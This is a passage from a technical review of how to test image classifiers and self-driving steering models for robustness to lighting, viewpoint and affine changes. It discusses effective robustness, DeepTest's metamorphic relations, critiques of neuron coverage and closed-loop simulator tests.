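Clean accuracy complicates the comparison. A better network tends to score higher on everything, so the two scores can rise together even if the transformations have nothing to do with the real change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, allowed for this by asking how much better a model does than its clean accuracy would lead one to expect. They call the difference effective robustness:

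$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the ordinary test set and $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy that ordinary models, trained without any special measures, reach on the shifted set at the same clean accuracy. For signs at dusk, the test would go like this:

1. Photograph signs of the same classes at dusk, and have people confirm that each one is readable. A perfect classifier would then lose nothing.
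2. Run every classifier on the original test images, on altered copies of them and on the dusk photographs.
3. Use the ordinary classifiers to fit $\beta$, once for the altered copies and once for the dusk photographs.
4. Calculate both values of $\rho$ for the remaining classifiers and see whether they rise together.

Taori and colleagues fitted $\beta$ as a straight line on a log-odds scale, which stretches the range near 100%. This scale suits sign classifiers because most of their clean accuracies are in that range.

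A training method with a positive $\rho$ isn't necessarily useful, because it may have lowered accuracy on both the clean and shifted sets, with a larger drop on the clean set. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which is how much the method changes a model's accuracy on the shifted set. A useful method improves both $\rho$ and relative robustness.

### An invented example with five classifiers

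All the numbers in this table are made up. The altered copies have random rotations and brightness changes, and the last two columns give $\rho$ in percentage points.

| Classifier | Clean | Altered copies | Dusk photographs | $\rho$, altered | $\rho$, dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: small network | 96% | 80% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| B: medium network | 98% | 89% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| C: large network | 99% | 94% | 89% | 0 | 0 |
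| D: B with rotation and brightness augmentation | 98% | 96% | 80% | +7 | 0 |
| E: B with photographs from more cameras and seasons | 98% | 90% | 86% | +1 | +6 |

For the first three classifiers, altering the images divides the odds of a correct answer by about 6, and dusk divides them by about 12. At the same ratios, classifier B's odds should fall from 49 to 1 on clean images to about 8 to 1 on altered copies (89% correct) and 4 to 1 at dusk (80% correct).

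D scores highest on the altered copies but is no better than B at dusk. A buyer who chose D for its transformation score would have been better off with C or E.

The correlation between the two $\rho$ columns is -0.11. Accuracy on altered copies and accuracy at dusk have a correlation of 0.80 across all five classifiers, but this is weak evidence that the check works, because it arises mostly from A being poor at everything and C being good at everything.

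Five classifiers are far too few for a reliable correlation. The tester also needs enough real photographs. With 400 different signs at dusk, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so E's lead over B would be clear only if the tester compared both classifiers sign by sign on the same photographs.

### Two studies of everyday photographs

Taori and colleagues ran this kind of test on 204 ImageNet classifiers. One of the real shifts they used was ImageNetV2, a new test set collected to reproduce the original. Across 78 ordinary models, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

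Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on artificially damaged images, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. The damage was mainly noise, blur, simulated weather and compression, averaged into one score, so this result provides little evidence about rotation or shear.

Some single alterations, including brightness, were better predictors than the average. But models trained on brightness changes showed no substantial effective robustness on the real shifts. A brightness score may therefore help when choosing among classifiers whose developers ignored it, but may stop being useful once developers train to raise it.

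Larger and more varied training sets were the main thing that helped, but they did not always help. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes did 2.1 points better than expected on real shifts of this kind, and one trained with the help of 300 million images did 1.1 points better. Another network trained on the same 300 million images did slightly worse than expected.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the general conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 photographs that were blurred when taken, and found that every method that helped with the artificial damage in ImageNet-C also helped with the real blur. They also collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of these after ordinary training and 53.2% after training with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts images by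 passing them through an image-processing network whose internals have been altered. The change in training hardly affected the error rate on ordinary photographs.

Hendrycks and colleagues also criticised ImageNetV2, on which accuracy is 11 to 14 points lower than on ImageNet. They cite an estimate that bias in how the set was collected accounts for most of this drop, and that the real drop is about 3.6 points. If so, there was little accuracy for any training method to recover.

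The two groups disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Taori and colleagues also tested the renditions, where the same combination of augmentations did 11.2 points better than expected. So augmentation clearly helped with one real shift and hardly at all with another, ImageNetV2. That dataset was not designed to vary light, angle or anything else in particular, so it is hard to see which transformation should have prepared a model for it. Transfer from artificial to real blur is much less surprising because the two look alike.

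### Cameras, years and countries

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested classifiers on shopfronts from Google Street View, which are closer to road scenes. The classifiers sorted the images into 20 types of business. They were trained on 200,000 images taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system, and the researchers then changed one condition at a time. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

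| Training | Same conditions | Older camera | Taken in 2017 | Taken in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |

The error was 1.4 points higher with the older camera, barely more than chance could produce with 10,000 images per test. AugMix lowered the error by 0.6 points with each camera, so it did not narrow the gap between them.

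Errors doubled on images of shops in France, and no augmentation helped much. Hendrycks and colleagues put this down to differences in architecture and shop design. Road signs also differ between countries, as the Austrian and German pictograms showed, and rotating or recolouring a sign from one country will not produce the other country's design.

### From dark signs to bright ones

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) reports a lighting experiment with real GTSRB images, and Alexander Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (dated 2024, posted online in 2025), reports a later version. Both versions train classifiers on dark images and test them on bright ones, which is the reverse of the usual worry about night driving.

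In the 2020 version, dark images have an average pixel value below 40 on the 8-bit scale, and bright images average more than 85. Turning a dark image into a bright one by multiplying every pixel value by the same factor would therefore take a factor of at least 2.1. If the BSI study used torchvision's definition, it trained with brightness factors between 0.9 and 1.1, which are far too small for this.

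The researchers changed the lighting with a generative network rather than a gain. They trained the network on unlabelled dark and bright images, and it learned to separate what a picture shows from how it is lit. It could then redraw a dark sign in many bright versions. They trained the classifier on the labelled dark signs and these redrawn copies. They tried random copies, the worst of several random copies, and copies found by gradient ascent.

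| Training | Accuracy on bright signs, 2020 | Accuracy on bright signs, thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 65.0% |
| Against tiny pixel changes | 34.7% | 67.6% |
| Redrawn copies, random | 48.3% | 82.0% |
| Redrawn copies, worst of ten | 50.4% | 79.1% |
| Redrawn copies, gradient ascent | 64.8% | 74.8% |

The thesis is inconsistent about how well the ordinary classifiers scored. Its text gives around 50%, with gains of 10 to 20 points, but its table gives 65.0% and 67.6%. Gradient ascent was the best method in 2020 but the worst of the three in the thesis. Still, training with redrawn copies beat ordinary training in every comparison, by 8 to 25 points in 2020 and 10 to 17 in the thesis.

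The generative network had seen real bright signs, though not the test images, so bright light was not wholly new to the system. A training set restricted to dark images may also contain few different physical signs, which alone could lower accuracy. Testing the classifier on unseen dark signs would show how much of the loss in accuracy is due to the light.

Neither table includes the comparison that matters most here, a classifier trained with ordinary gain or gamma changes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a simple brightness transformation would have done as well as the learned one. The researchers also didn't test whether the classifiers' scores on artificially brightened copies predicted their results on real bright signs. Anyone with GTSRB could run both tests.

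Other results in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* suggest that the realism of the generated pictures matters. The researchers trained the generative network to turn low-contrast pictures of house numbers into high-contrast ones, and saved it at several stages of training. The earliest version produced random noise, and a classifier trained on its output did about as well as one with ordinary training. Classifiers trained with later versions did progressively better on real high-contrast pictures.

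They also used the lighting changes learned from GTSRB to train a classifier on the Belgian signs in CURE-TSR. Accuracy on dark Belgian signs rose from 47.6% to 73.0% at best. The makers of CURE-TSR probably darkened these images with software. If so, artificial darkness is similar enough to real darkness that training on one can help with the other.

Lighting changes can be much more harmful in combination than alone. One classifier of real house numbers was trained on pictures that were dark or high in contrast, then tested on pictures that were both bright and low in contrast. It scored 13.6%, little better than guessing among ten digits. With learned imitations of both changes, it scored 49.9%.

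### Harsh sun and side cameras

*Adapting Semantic Segmentation Models for Changes in Illumination and Camera Perspective* (Zhou, Zyner and colleagues, 2018) tests the two simple transformations that matter most here, a gamma change for light and a skew for viewpoint, on photographs from a real car. The paper covers segmentation, so its results may not carry over to sign classifiers.

The team had trained its model on Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes, and then on about 170 images from the area around the University of Sydney. A single forward-facing camera took the local images, mostly in cloudy weather. The team then fitted three wide-angle cameras, one facing forward and tilted down 15 degrees, and two turned 40 degrees to the sides. The old model did badly in summer sun, with deep shadows and overexposed areas. The team labelled 40 images from each new camera for testing.

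To vary the lighting, they drew a new gamma for each training image from a bell curve centred on 1, and tried ten widths for the curve. The table gives overlap scores for the forward camera, where higher is better. The first column shows scores after training on Cityscapes alone, and the second after further training on the cloudy local images.

| Augmentation | Cityscapes only | With local images |
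|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Flips, crops, noise and blur | 28.3% | 42.9% |
| Gamma, best of ten widths | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| Gamma, mean of ten widths | 29.0% | 43.5% |

Zhou and colleagues report gains of 6.1 and 3.4 points for the best width. They chose it on the same 40 images that they used for the score, so some of that gain is luck. The results also vary a lot between widths, and with Cityscapes alone one of the ten widths did worse than no augmentation. The mean over all ten is a fairer guide, with gains of 2.5 and 1.2 points. These are barely more than the gains from flips, crops, noise and blur, none of which imitates sunlight. Gamma probably helped a little, although it can't imitate shadows, and the local images helped much more.

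The gamma setting that did best on sunlit images from Sydney lowered the overlap score from 66.8% to 64.5% on the Cityscapes validation images, which contain few harsh shadows. A developer who looked only at familiar images would have rejected that setting.

The viewpoint result is more convincing. The skew is a homography that stretches one side of the image, roughly as turning the camera would. Adding skew to the training data raised the overlap score by up to 5.7 points on the left camera and 3.6 on the right, but made little difference on the forward one. All three new cameras are of the same type and took pictures in similarly difficult light, so the forward camera serves as a control. If skew had helped only by making the training data more varied, the score should have risen on the forward camera too.

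Skews of 20 to 50 degrees worked best, which fits cameras turned by 40 degrees. Results for parked cars improved most on the left. Sydney traffic drives on the left, so cars parked on that side are closer to the camera and perspective changes their shape more. These gains also come from choosing the best setting on the test images, but the pattern across the cameras is harder to attribute to chance.

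### Objects seen from another side

The results for viewpoint are weaker in classification. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted photographs of clothes by viewing angle, garment size, how much of the garment was hidden, and camera zoom. They trained on 48,000 images with each of these four attributes kept at one setting, then changed one attribute at a time in the tests. The scores are mean average precision, a measure for images that can have several correct labels, and higher is better.

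| Training | Same conditions | Worn, other view | Not worn | Small garment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6 | 63.2 | 50.5 | 39.4 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 66.6 | 57.3 | 39.4 |
| Pretraining on about 14 million images | 80.8 | 67.3 | 63.0 | 40.0 |

The paper is inconsistent about which view was used for training and which for testing. According to its text, the models were trained on clothes seen from the side or back, but its results list that view among the tests. Either way, the second column of scores is for clothes worn by a person and seen from a side that was missing in training. The ordinary network scored 14 points lower there than under the original conditions. AugMix, which includes shifts of the image, raised that lower score by 3.4 points, but it also raised the score under the original conditions by 2.8, so it did almost nothing to help with the new viewpoint in particular.

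Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method helped more than its gain in ordinary performance would explain. That seems right on average, but pretraining raised the score for clothes that nobody was wearing by 12.5 points, four times its gain under the original conditions. A shirt on a table differs from a worn one in shape as well as angle, so this result is less relevant to road signs, which are flat and stiff.

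Affine training should carry over better to signs than to clothes, because a sign seen from 40 degrees to one side shows the same face, only narrower, while a shirt seen from behind shows parts that no transformation of the front view can supply. The clothing scores can't confirm this.

Small garments are a warning for signs in the distance. They halved the score, and neither AugMix nor pretraining helped.

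### A viewpoint test hidden in GTSRB

Video is an easy source of real viewpoint changes, since each frame shows the object from a slightly different position. Taori and colleagues used two sets of labelled video frames. For each chosen frame, they counted the classifier as wrong if it misclassified any frame within ten frames on either side. This is like a worst-case search over small transformations, but with real changes between images.

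Most of the special training methods gave no benefit. On one of the sets, networks trained against tiny pixel changes did 6.7 points better than expected and were steadier from frame to frame, but their accuracy was still 8.5 points lower on average than that of comparable networks with ordinary training.

The GTSRB test set has 30 frames of each of its 421 signs, taken as the car approached, so a tester can measure robustness to real changes of distance and angle without taking new photographs. Among the signs whose middle frame the classifier gets right, the robustness score is the share for which it also gets the other 29 frames right. With a dozen or more classifiers, the tester can then see whether those that score high under artificial scaling and shear also score high on these real frames, after allowing for clean accuracy.

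This tests only a narrow kind of change, because the car always approaches from the front. The earliest frames are also the smallest, so failures on them may come more from low resolution than from the angle.

### Changing the viewpoint and nothing else

A photograph taken from another position usually differs in more than viewpoint. In Sydney, the new cameras had wider lenses than the old one, and the sun was out. A test with such images measures the combined effect of these differences, so any of them could have caused a model's failure.

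Rendering avoids the problem because the tester can keep the light and background constant while turning the sign by exactly 40 degrees. To avoid counting failures caused by the sign's artificial look, the tester can also render the front view and count only signs that the classifier gets right from the front.

A tester on foot can also make a nearly controlled comparison with a real camera. They photograph a sign from the front and, a minute later, from 40 degrees to the side, at the same distance and in almost the same light. They then squeeze the front view to 77% of its width, the affine imitation of that angle, and run the classifier on the squeezed copy and the real side view.

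This allows a prediction for each sign as well as for each model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gets 200 signs right from the front but 20 of them wrong from the side. If it fails on the squeezed copies of 16 of those 20 signs and 9 of the other 180, the check has found 80% of the real failures and raised false alarms for 5% of the signs that the classifier gets right from the side. The check would then be a good substitute for testing every sign from the side. If the classifier fails on the copies of only 2 of the 20, the check has missed 18 real failures, even if the total number of failures matches.

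The same design works for lighting. A fixed camera can photograph a sign at noon and again at dusk, and the tester compares the dusk picture with a darkened copy of the noon picture.

### Models that barely use the picture

Newer driving systems often use models that do more than classify a crop. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 33 models that build a view of the scene from above. The models detect objects, segment maps, estimate depth or predict which parts of the space around the car are occupied. Pretraining and using a long history of earlier frames both made the models more robust to unfamiliar data. The pretraining result agrees with the work on ImageNet classifiers, although extra data helped those classifiers only some of the time.

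*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) presents DriveBench, which tests vision-language models with multiple-choice and open-ended questions about what is in a driving scene, what will happen next and what the car should do. Its 200 frames come from the training part of DriveLM, an earlier set of driving questions, so a model fine-tuned on DriveLM may have seen them before.

DriveBench has 17 settings, including clean images, damaged images and no image at all. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) recounts that models often gave plausible answers without properly using the picture. In the DriveLM questions about the car's behaviour, about 78.6% of the correct answers are "going straight", so a model can score well without using the picture. DriveBench uses frames chosen to reduce this imbalance.

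A model that ignores the image is unaffected by any change to it, so a small drop in accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 80% of the behaviour questions correctly on clean images and 79% on rotated ones. Always answering "going straight" would score 78.6%, so the model beats that baseline by only 1.4 points on clean images, and rotation removes one of those points.

A sign classifier can also get a high robustness score while ignoring the image. A broken classifier that answers "speed limit 50" for every image is right only on images of that sign, but it stays right on them however the tester turns or darkens them, so its robustness score is 100%. Its low clean accuracy makes the fault obvious when the classes are balanced, but the fault is harder to see when most test images have the same correct answer. For any model that receives text, map data or earlier frames along with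 the picture, the tester should repeat the check with the picture blanked out. If the score hardly falls, the model would probably have passed under any transformation.

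## Checks on models that steer or control a car

A sign classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a steering model outputs an angle, and a range of angles may keep the car safely in its lane. The tester has to decide how large an error counts as a failure, and whether altering the picture should have changed the angle. Steering errors also affect the car's position and therefore the next picture, so testing single frames can miss much of what happens on the road.

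### A rule instead of a right answer

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's outputs for related inputs should be related. Testers use such rules when they don't know the correct output. Tian and colleagues give the example of a program $p$ that adds two numbers. For any $a$ and $b$, $p(a, b)$ should equal $p(a, 0) + p(b, 0)$, so a tester can catch some faults without knowing the correct sums.

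The simplest relation for a steering model is that the steering angle should stay the same when the image gets lighter or darker. Testing this doesn't require anyone to label the frame with a correct angle. But the angle nearly always changes a little, and a change of half a degree is harmless, so requiring an exact match would report many false failures.

DeepTest, the tool that Tian and colleagues built in 2017, uses a looser rule. An altered frame passes if

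$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\,\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human label for frame $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the model's angle for the altered copy, and $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's mean squared error on the unaltered frames. The tester chooses $\lambda$, and a larger value allows larger errors.

Tian and colleagues tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a steering competition run by Udacity. Chauffeur's mean squared error is 0.06, apparently on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, the largest steering angle in the data. If so, its typical error is about 6 degrees, and with $\lambda = 5$ a transformed copy passes unless the model is off by more than 14 degrees. Epoch's mean squared error is 0.10, which raises the limit to about 18 degrees. The test is therefore more lenient for the weaker model, and violations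 at this setting are large steering errors.

The looser rule compares the output with a human label, not with the model's own output for the original frame. So it needs labelled frames, which the strict rule did not. It also counts a violation if the model was already far off on the original and the alteration made no difference. This was probably rare, because the altered copies that broke the rule had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their originals.

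### When the steering ought to change

Tian and colleagues expect the steering to stay about the same under any change of light or weather, and under affine transformations with small parameter values. This is sensible for changes of light as long as the road remains visible, but it holds for a sideways shift only if the shift is tiny.

When a camera turns left, the scene moves right in the picture. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a frame shifted 50 pixels to the right looks like one from a car pointing 2.9 degrees further left. A car pointing that way should steer right to stay in its lane. A model that gave the same steering angle for both frames would not be responding to the direction of the road.

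A tester can still use shifted frames by choosing a relation that predicts how the angle should change:

| Altered frame | Expected angle | Where the relation breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter or darker | About the same | Lane markings disappear |
| Rolled by 1 or 2 degrees | About the same | Larger angles; empty corners |
| Shifted to the right | Further to the right | Part of the lane leaves the frame |
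| Mirrored left to right | Same size, opposite direction | The car seems to be in the wrong lane |

DeepTest includes large transformations. It shifts frames diagonally by 10 to 100 pixels, enlarges them by factors of 1.5 to 6, and shears them by up to 1.0, which slants vertical edges by 45 degrees. If the frame keeps its size, a sixfold enlargement leaves 1/36 of the scene in view.

Tian and colleagues knew that nobody can easily say what the right steering angle is after a 30 degree rotation. They therefore counted failures only for settings that pass a filter:

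$$\big|\text{MSE}_{(\text{trans},\,\text{param})} - \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}\big| \le \epsilon$$

The first term is the model's mean squared error over all frames altered with one transformation at one setting. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, Chauffeur's failures under a 12 degree rotation count only if its mean squared error at that angle is at most 0.09.

This filter removes settings that change the correct answer, but it also removes settings that the model cannot handle. If a 12-degree rotation made Chauffeur steer off the road in most frames, its mean squared error would rise far above 0.09, and DeepTest would report no failures for that angle. The remaining affine failures are isolated mistakes at settings where the model mostly does well, so counting them does not measure how robust the model is to affine changes.

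### What the 6,339 violations consist of

With $\lambda = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$, DeepTest reported 6,339 violations:

| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 128 | 44 | 15 | 187 |
| Translation, scaling, shear, rotation | 21 | 58 | 23 | 102 |
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
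| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |

The paper's text swaps the totals for fog and rain, but its tables match each other and the figures above.

One model in fog accounts for almost two thirds of the violations. The simple transformations in the first three rows produced only 330, but this count is not comparable with the rest because Tian and colleagues filtered only these rows. They left fog and rain unfiltered because neither should change the correct steering. They could not filter out individual alterations in the guided search, which combines several.

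Rotation produced 13 violations for Epoch and none for the other two models, Chauffeur and Rambo. They may have handled rotated frames well, or so badly that the filter removed every angle.

The error count also depends on $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$. For simple transformations with $\epsilon = 0.03$, it falls from 23,391 at $\lambda = 1$ to 330 at $\lambda = 5$ and 3 at $\lambda = 10$. At $\lambda = 5$, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increases it from 95 to 641. A report of "thousands of errors" in a steering model therefore means little unless it includes the tolerance.

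Tian and colleagues examined the reported failures by hand and judged 130 of them, or 2%, to be false positives, meaning the steering was safe. The false positive rate was 8% for simple transformations and under 1% for fog. They describe this inspection as subjective and approximate.

They also retrained Epoch on the original training data plus a random 66% of the frames with added fog and rain. They tested it on the remaining 34% and the unaltered versions of those frames.

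The mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. It hardly changed on the unaltered frames, going from 0.10 to 0.09.

The frames come from video, so a random split puts nearly identical neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets. Part of the gain may come from this overlap. Tian and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with affine or brightness changes, or with the other two models.

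### Searching for inactive neurons

The guided search in the table above is designed to raise neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that the test images activate. DeepTest counts a neuron as activated if its output, scaled relative to its layer, exceeds 0.2.

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that its tests activate. *DeepXplore* (2017) adapted it from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. Code coverage is of little use for neural networks because a network runs much the same code for every image, and the differences in its behaviour come from its weights. Neuron coverage is harder to raise than code coverage. All 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set together activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

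DeepTest's search works through a stack of images, which at first holds only unaltered frames:

1. It takes an image from the stack and applies two transformations with random settings. Transformations that recently raised coverage for this image get priority.
2. If the new image activates neurons that no earlier image had activated, the search keeps it as a test and adds it to the stack.
3. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the search moves on to the next image in the stack.

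The guided search raises coverage with few images. Tian and colleagues first applied seven transformations, at ten settings each, to 100 frames. The resulting 7,000 images raised coverage in Chauffeur's image-processing part from 46% to 75%, while the guided search reached 88% with 254 images. For Epoch, the 7,000 images raised coverage from 25% to 41%, and the guided search reached 51% with 221 images.

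Higher coverage is useful only if it helps to find faults. As support, Tian and colleagues report that coverage correlates with the steering angle. The rank correlation is 0.78 for Epoch, but -0.10 for Chauffeur and -0.11 for Rambo. Even the two small correlations are statistically significant because there are so many frames. At most, the correlations show that different angles involve different neurons, not that searching for inactive neurons finds errors.

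The search also has a practical flaw, because it returns altered images to the stack and can alter them repeatedly. DeepTest's strongest contrast setting multiplies pixel values by 3, and its strongest brightness setting adds 100. Two rounds of contrast followed by brightness at these settings turn any picture white, because even a black pixel rises to 100 in the first round and 400 in the second, which the software clips to 255.

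In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the public versions of DeepTest and DeepXplore. They found that many of the resulting driving scenes were completely white but kept their original steering labels, even though no person or program can work out a steering angle from a white frame. This is hard to reconcile with Tian and colleagues' hand inspection, which found only 46 false positives among the 820 failures from the guided search. The two groups may have used different settings, but the white images make the 820 failures less convincing.

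### What later work found about coverage

Coverage-guided tools had found faults, but they had also searched for adversarial examples, which are images altered specifically to fool the network. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) made the early objection that the faults were more likely to come from that search than from high coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by adding a coverage term to two standard methods of generating adversarial examples. Increasing the term's weight let them search for images that activated more neurons as well as fooling the model. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, including two DAVE-2 steering models, and measured how coverage correlated with the share of images that fooled the network. They divided the steering angles into steps of 2 degrees so that they could count steering errors in the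 same way as wrong labels.

Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. The average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% at its highest weight. The images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose.

An experiment with MNIST digits shows how a search can raise coverage without testing much. Images of an 8 activate more of the network than images of most other digits, so a search can easily raise coverage by making other digits resemble an 8. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with equal numbers of all ten digits and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8.

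Neuron coverage also depends on the threshold the tester chooses for calling a neuron active. Across the eight networks, the original test images activated an average of 86% of neurons with a threshold of 0, 23% with 0.2 and 1% with 0.75.

Harel-Canada and colleagues altered individual pixels in their main experiment, not angles or brightness, so their correlations may not apply exactly to a search over affine transformations. They claim only that coverage is a poor target for generating tests, not that it is useless. Their conclusion has held up in a replication on image classifiers, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which found that coverage-driven methods revealed fewer defects than gradient-based ones. Retraining on tests that raised coverage also gave no better models than retraining on other tests.

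Newer measures also have flaws. Neural Coverage, from 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely each neuron's outputs vary and how the outputs of different neurons vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that adding tests can lower this score. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and -10, the variance of those outputs is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and -5 lowers it to 62.5.

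The inventors of Neural Coverage ignored any image that would lower the score, so the result depends on the order of the images. The score ends at 62.5 if the images with outputs of +5 and -5 come first, and at 100 if they come last. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to tell when they have done enough testing.

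Kim and colleagues add that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. A test set of only extreme cases may find many errors while leaving ordinary driving almost untested. For affine and colour changes, a tester can avoid this problem by covering the range of angles, shifts and gains directly, which requires no assumption about neurons.

### Letting the altered pictures drive the car

DeepTest runs a model on recorded frames, so the model's steering has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, a simulator renders a frame, the test software alters it, and the model uses the altered frame to steer. The simulator then moves the car and renders the next frame from the car's new position.

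In closed-loop tests, the tester does not need to specify the correct steering angle for a shifted frame. The simulator tracks the car's position, so the tester can count a failure when the car leaves the lane.

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran such tests in 2025 with a DAVE-2 model that controls both the steering and the throttle. They used two simulators, one from Udacity and one for Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale self-driving model car. For each alteration, the car drove ten tracks at each of five strengths, for a total of 50 runs per simulator. A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds.

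The software has to alter every frame before the next one is due, or the delay itself could cause a crash. Lambertenghi and colleagues set a limit of 33.3 milliseconds. Most alterations took less than 10 milliseconds, but zoom blur took 95.6, so the researchers left it out.

They also excluded rotation, shear and mirroring because these can make it impossible even for a person to choose a valid driving command. Their example is a 180-degree rotation, which turns the road upside down. This justifies limiting the angle but not omitting rotation altogether, since a loose camera bracket could easily tilt every frame by 2 degrees. The certified steering test described earlier covers rotations of that size, but only for single frames.

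The table gives the share of successful runs, averaged over the five strengths. It also gives the overlap score of SegFormer, a separate segmentation model that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested on single images, without affine changes.

| Alteration | Segmentation overlap | Success, Udacity | Success, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
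| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| White balance | 0.66 | 94% | 92% |
| Greyscale | 0.66 | 66% | 88% |
| Higher saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Translation | not tested | 20% | 64% |
| Scaling | not tested | 70% | 46% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

Translation was the most harmful of these changes in Udacity, while scaling and higher saturation were the most harmful in Donkey Car. Changing the contrast made little difference in Udacity but caused nearly half of the Donkey Car runs to fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the simulators' physics, because Udacity simulates wheel friction to move the car and Donkey Car uses a simpler model of motion. But they also trained a separate driving model in each simulator, so the models may differ in how well they handle these changes.

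Small differences in the table mean little. The gap between 92% and 96% under brightness changes is two runs out of 50.

The type of failure is also informative. With higher saturation in Donkey Car, the car never left the road, and all 27 failures were timeouts. The colour change had disturbed the throttle, which a test of steering angles alone would have missed. With translation in Udacity, the car left its lane 29 times and ran out of time 11 times.

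A car can also drive worse on runs that still succeed. When the brightness changed in Udacity, successful runs took an average of 123 seconds, compared with 97 seconds on unaltered frames. The jitter score, which measures how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes relative to lane width, rose from 2.8% to 12.2%.

### Why a constant shift is so harmful

The closed-loop test applies the same shift to every frame in a run, much as a misaligned camera would. The model cannot distinguish a shifted image from one taken when the car is pointing in the wrong direction.

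Suppose a model steers towards the middle of the lane 10 m ahead. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, shifting every frame sideways by 50 pixels makes that point appear 0.5 m to one side. The model steers towards the wrong point until the car is 0.5 m off centre. From there, the middle of the lane appears straight ahead in the shifted picture, so the model stops correcting.

In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side. A 50 pixel shift leaves it inside the lane on a straight road, but a 100 pixel shift puts it 1 m off centre and over the line. The model may be doing what its developers trained it to do, so a failure under a constant shift can be a reason to recalibrate the camera automatically instead of retraining the model.

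### Why frame errors and driving failures diverge

Impulse noise, which adds scattered bright and dark pixels, lowered the segmentation score from 0.66 to 0.41 but hardly affected the driving. Changing the contrast affected the driving in Donkey Car but hardly affected the segmentation score. The segmentation and driving models are different, so the comparison shows only that results for one part of a car's software do not carry over to another. A single steering model can also drive well despite large errors on individual frames, or crash despite small ones, because of how errors combine over time.

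If the front wheels are off by a small constant angle $\delta$, in radians, the car drifts sideways by about

$$y = \frac{v^2\,\delta}{2L}\,t^2$$

where $v$ is the speed, $L$ the distance between the axles and $t$ the time. At 10 metres per second with $L = 2.7$ m, an error of just 1 degree moves the car 1.3 m in two seconds, which is enough to leave the lane.

Now suppose that the model is wrong by 5 degrees in every frame, alternately to the left and to the right, at 20 frames per second. The errors largely cancel, and after two seconds the car is only about 16 cm off its path. The mean squared error is 25 in this case and 1 in the other, so a test on recorded frames would rank the two models in the wrong order.

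The calculation leaves out feedback. As the car drifts, the next frames show it closer to the edge of the lane, and a good model steers back. A steady 1 degree error may then only hold the car slightly off centre. But feedback can also increase the error. If the person who recorded the training frames drove near the middle of the lane, the model has seen few frames from the edge. A small error can take the car there, where the model makes larger errors. A test on frames from the same kind of driving does not cover those positions.

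Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that tests on recorded images are not enough to reveal failures of the whole system. Their experiment doesn't measure how far image tests and whole-system tests disagree for DAVE-2, because they report no frame-by-frame steering errors for the runs. A tester could measure this by having a second controller, given the car's exact position, calculate the correct steering angle at every step. Comparing its angles with the model's would show which kinds of steering error in individual frames come before a crash.

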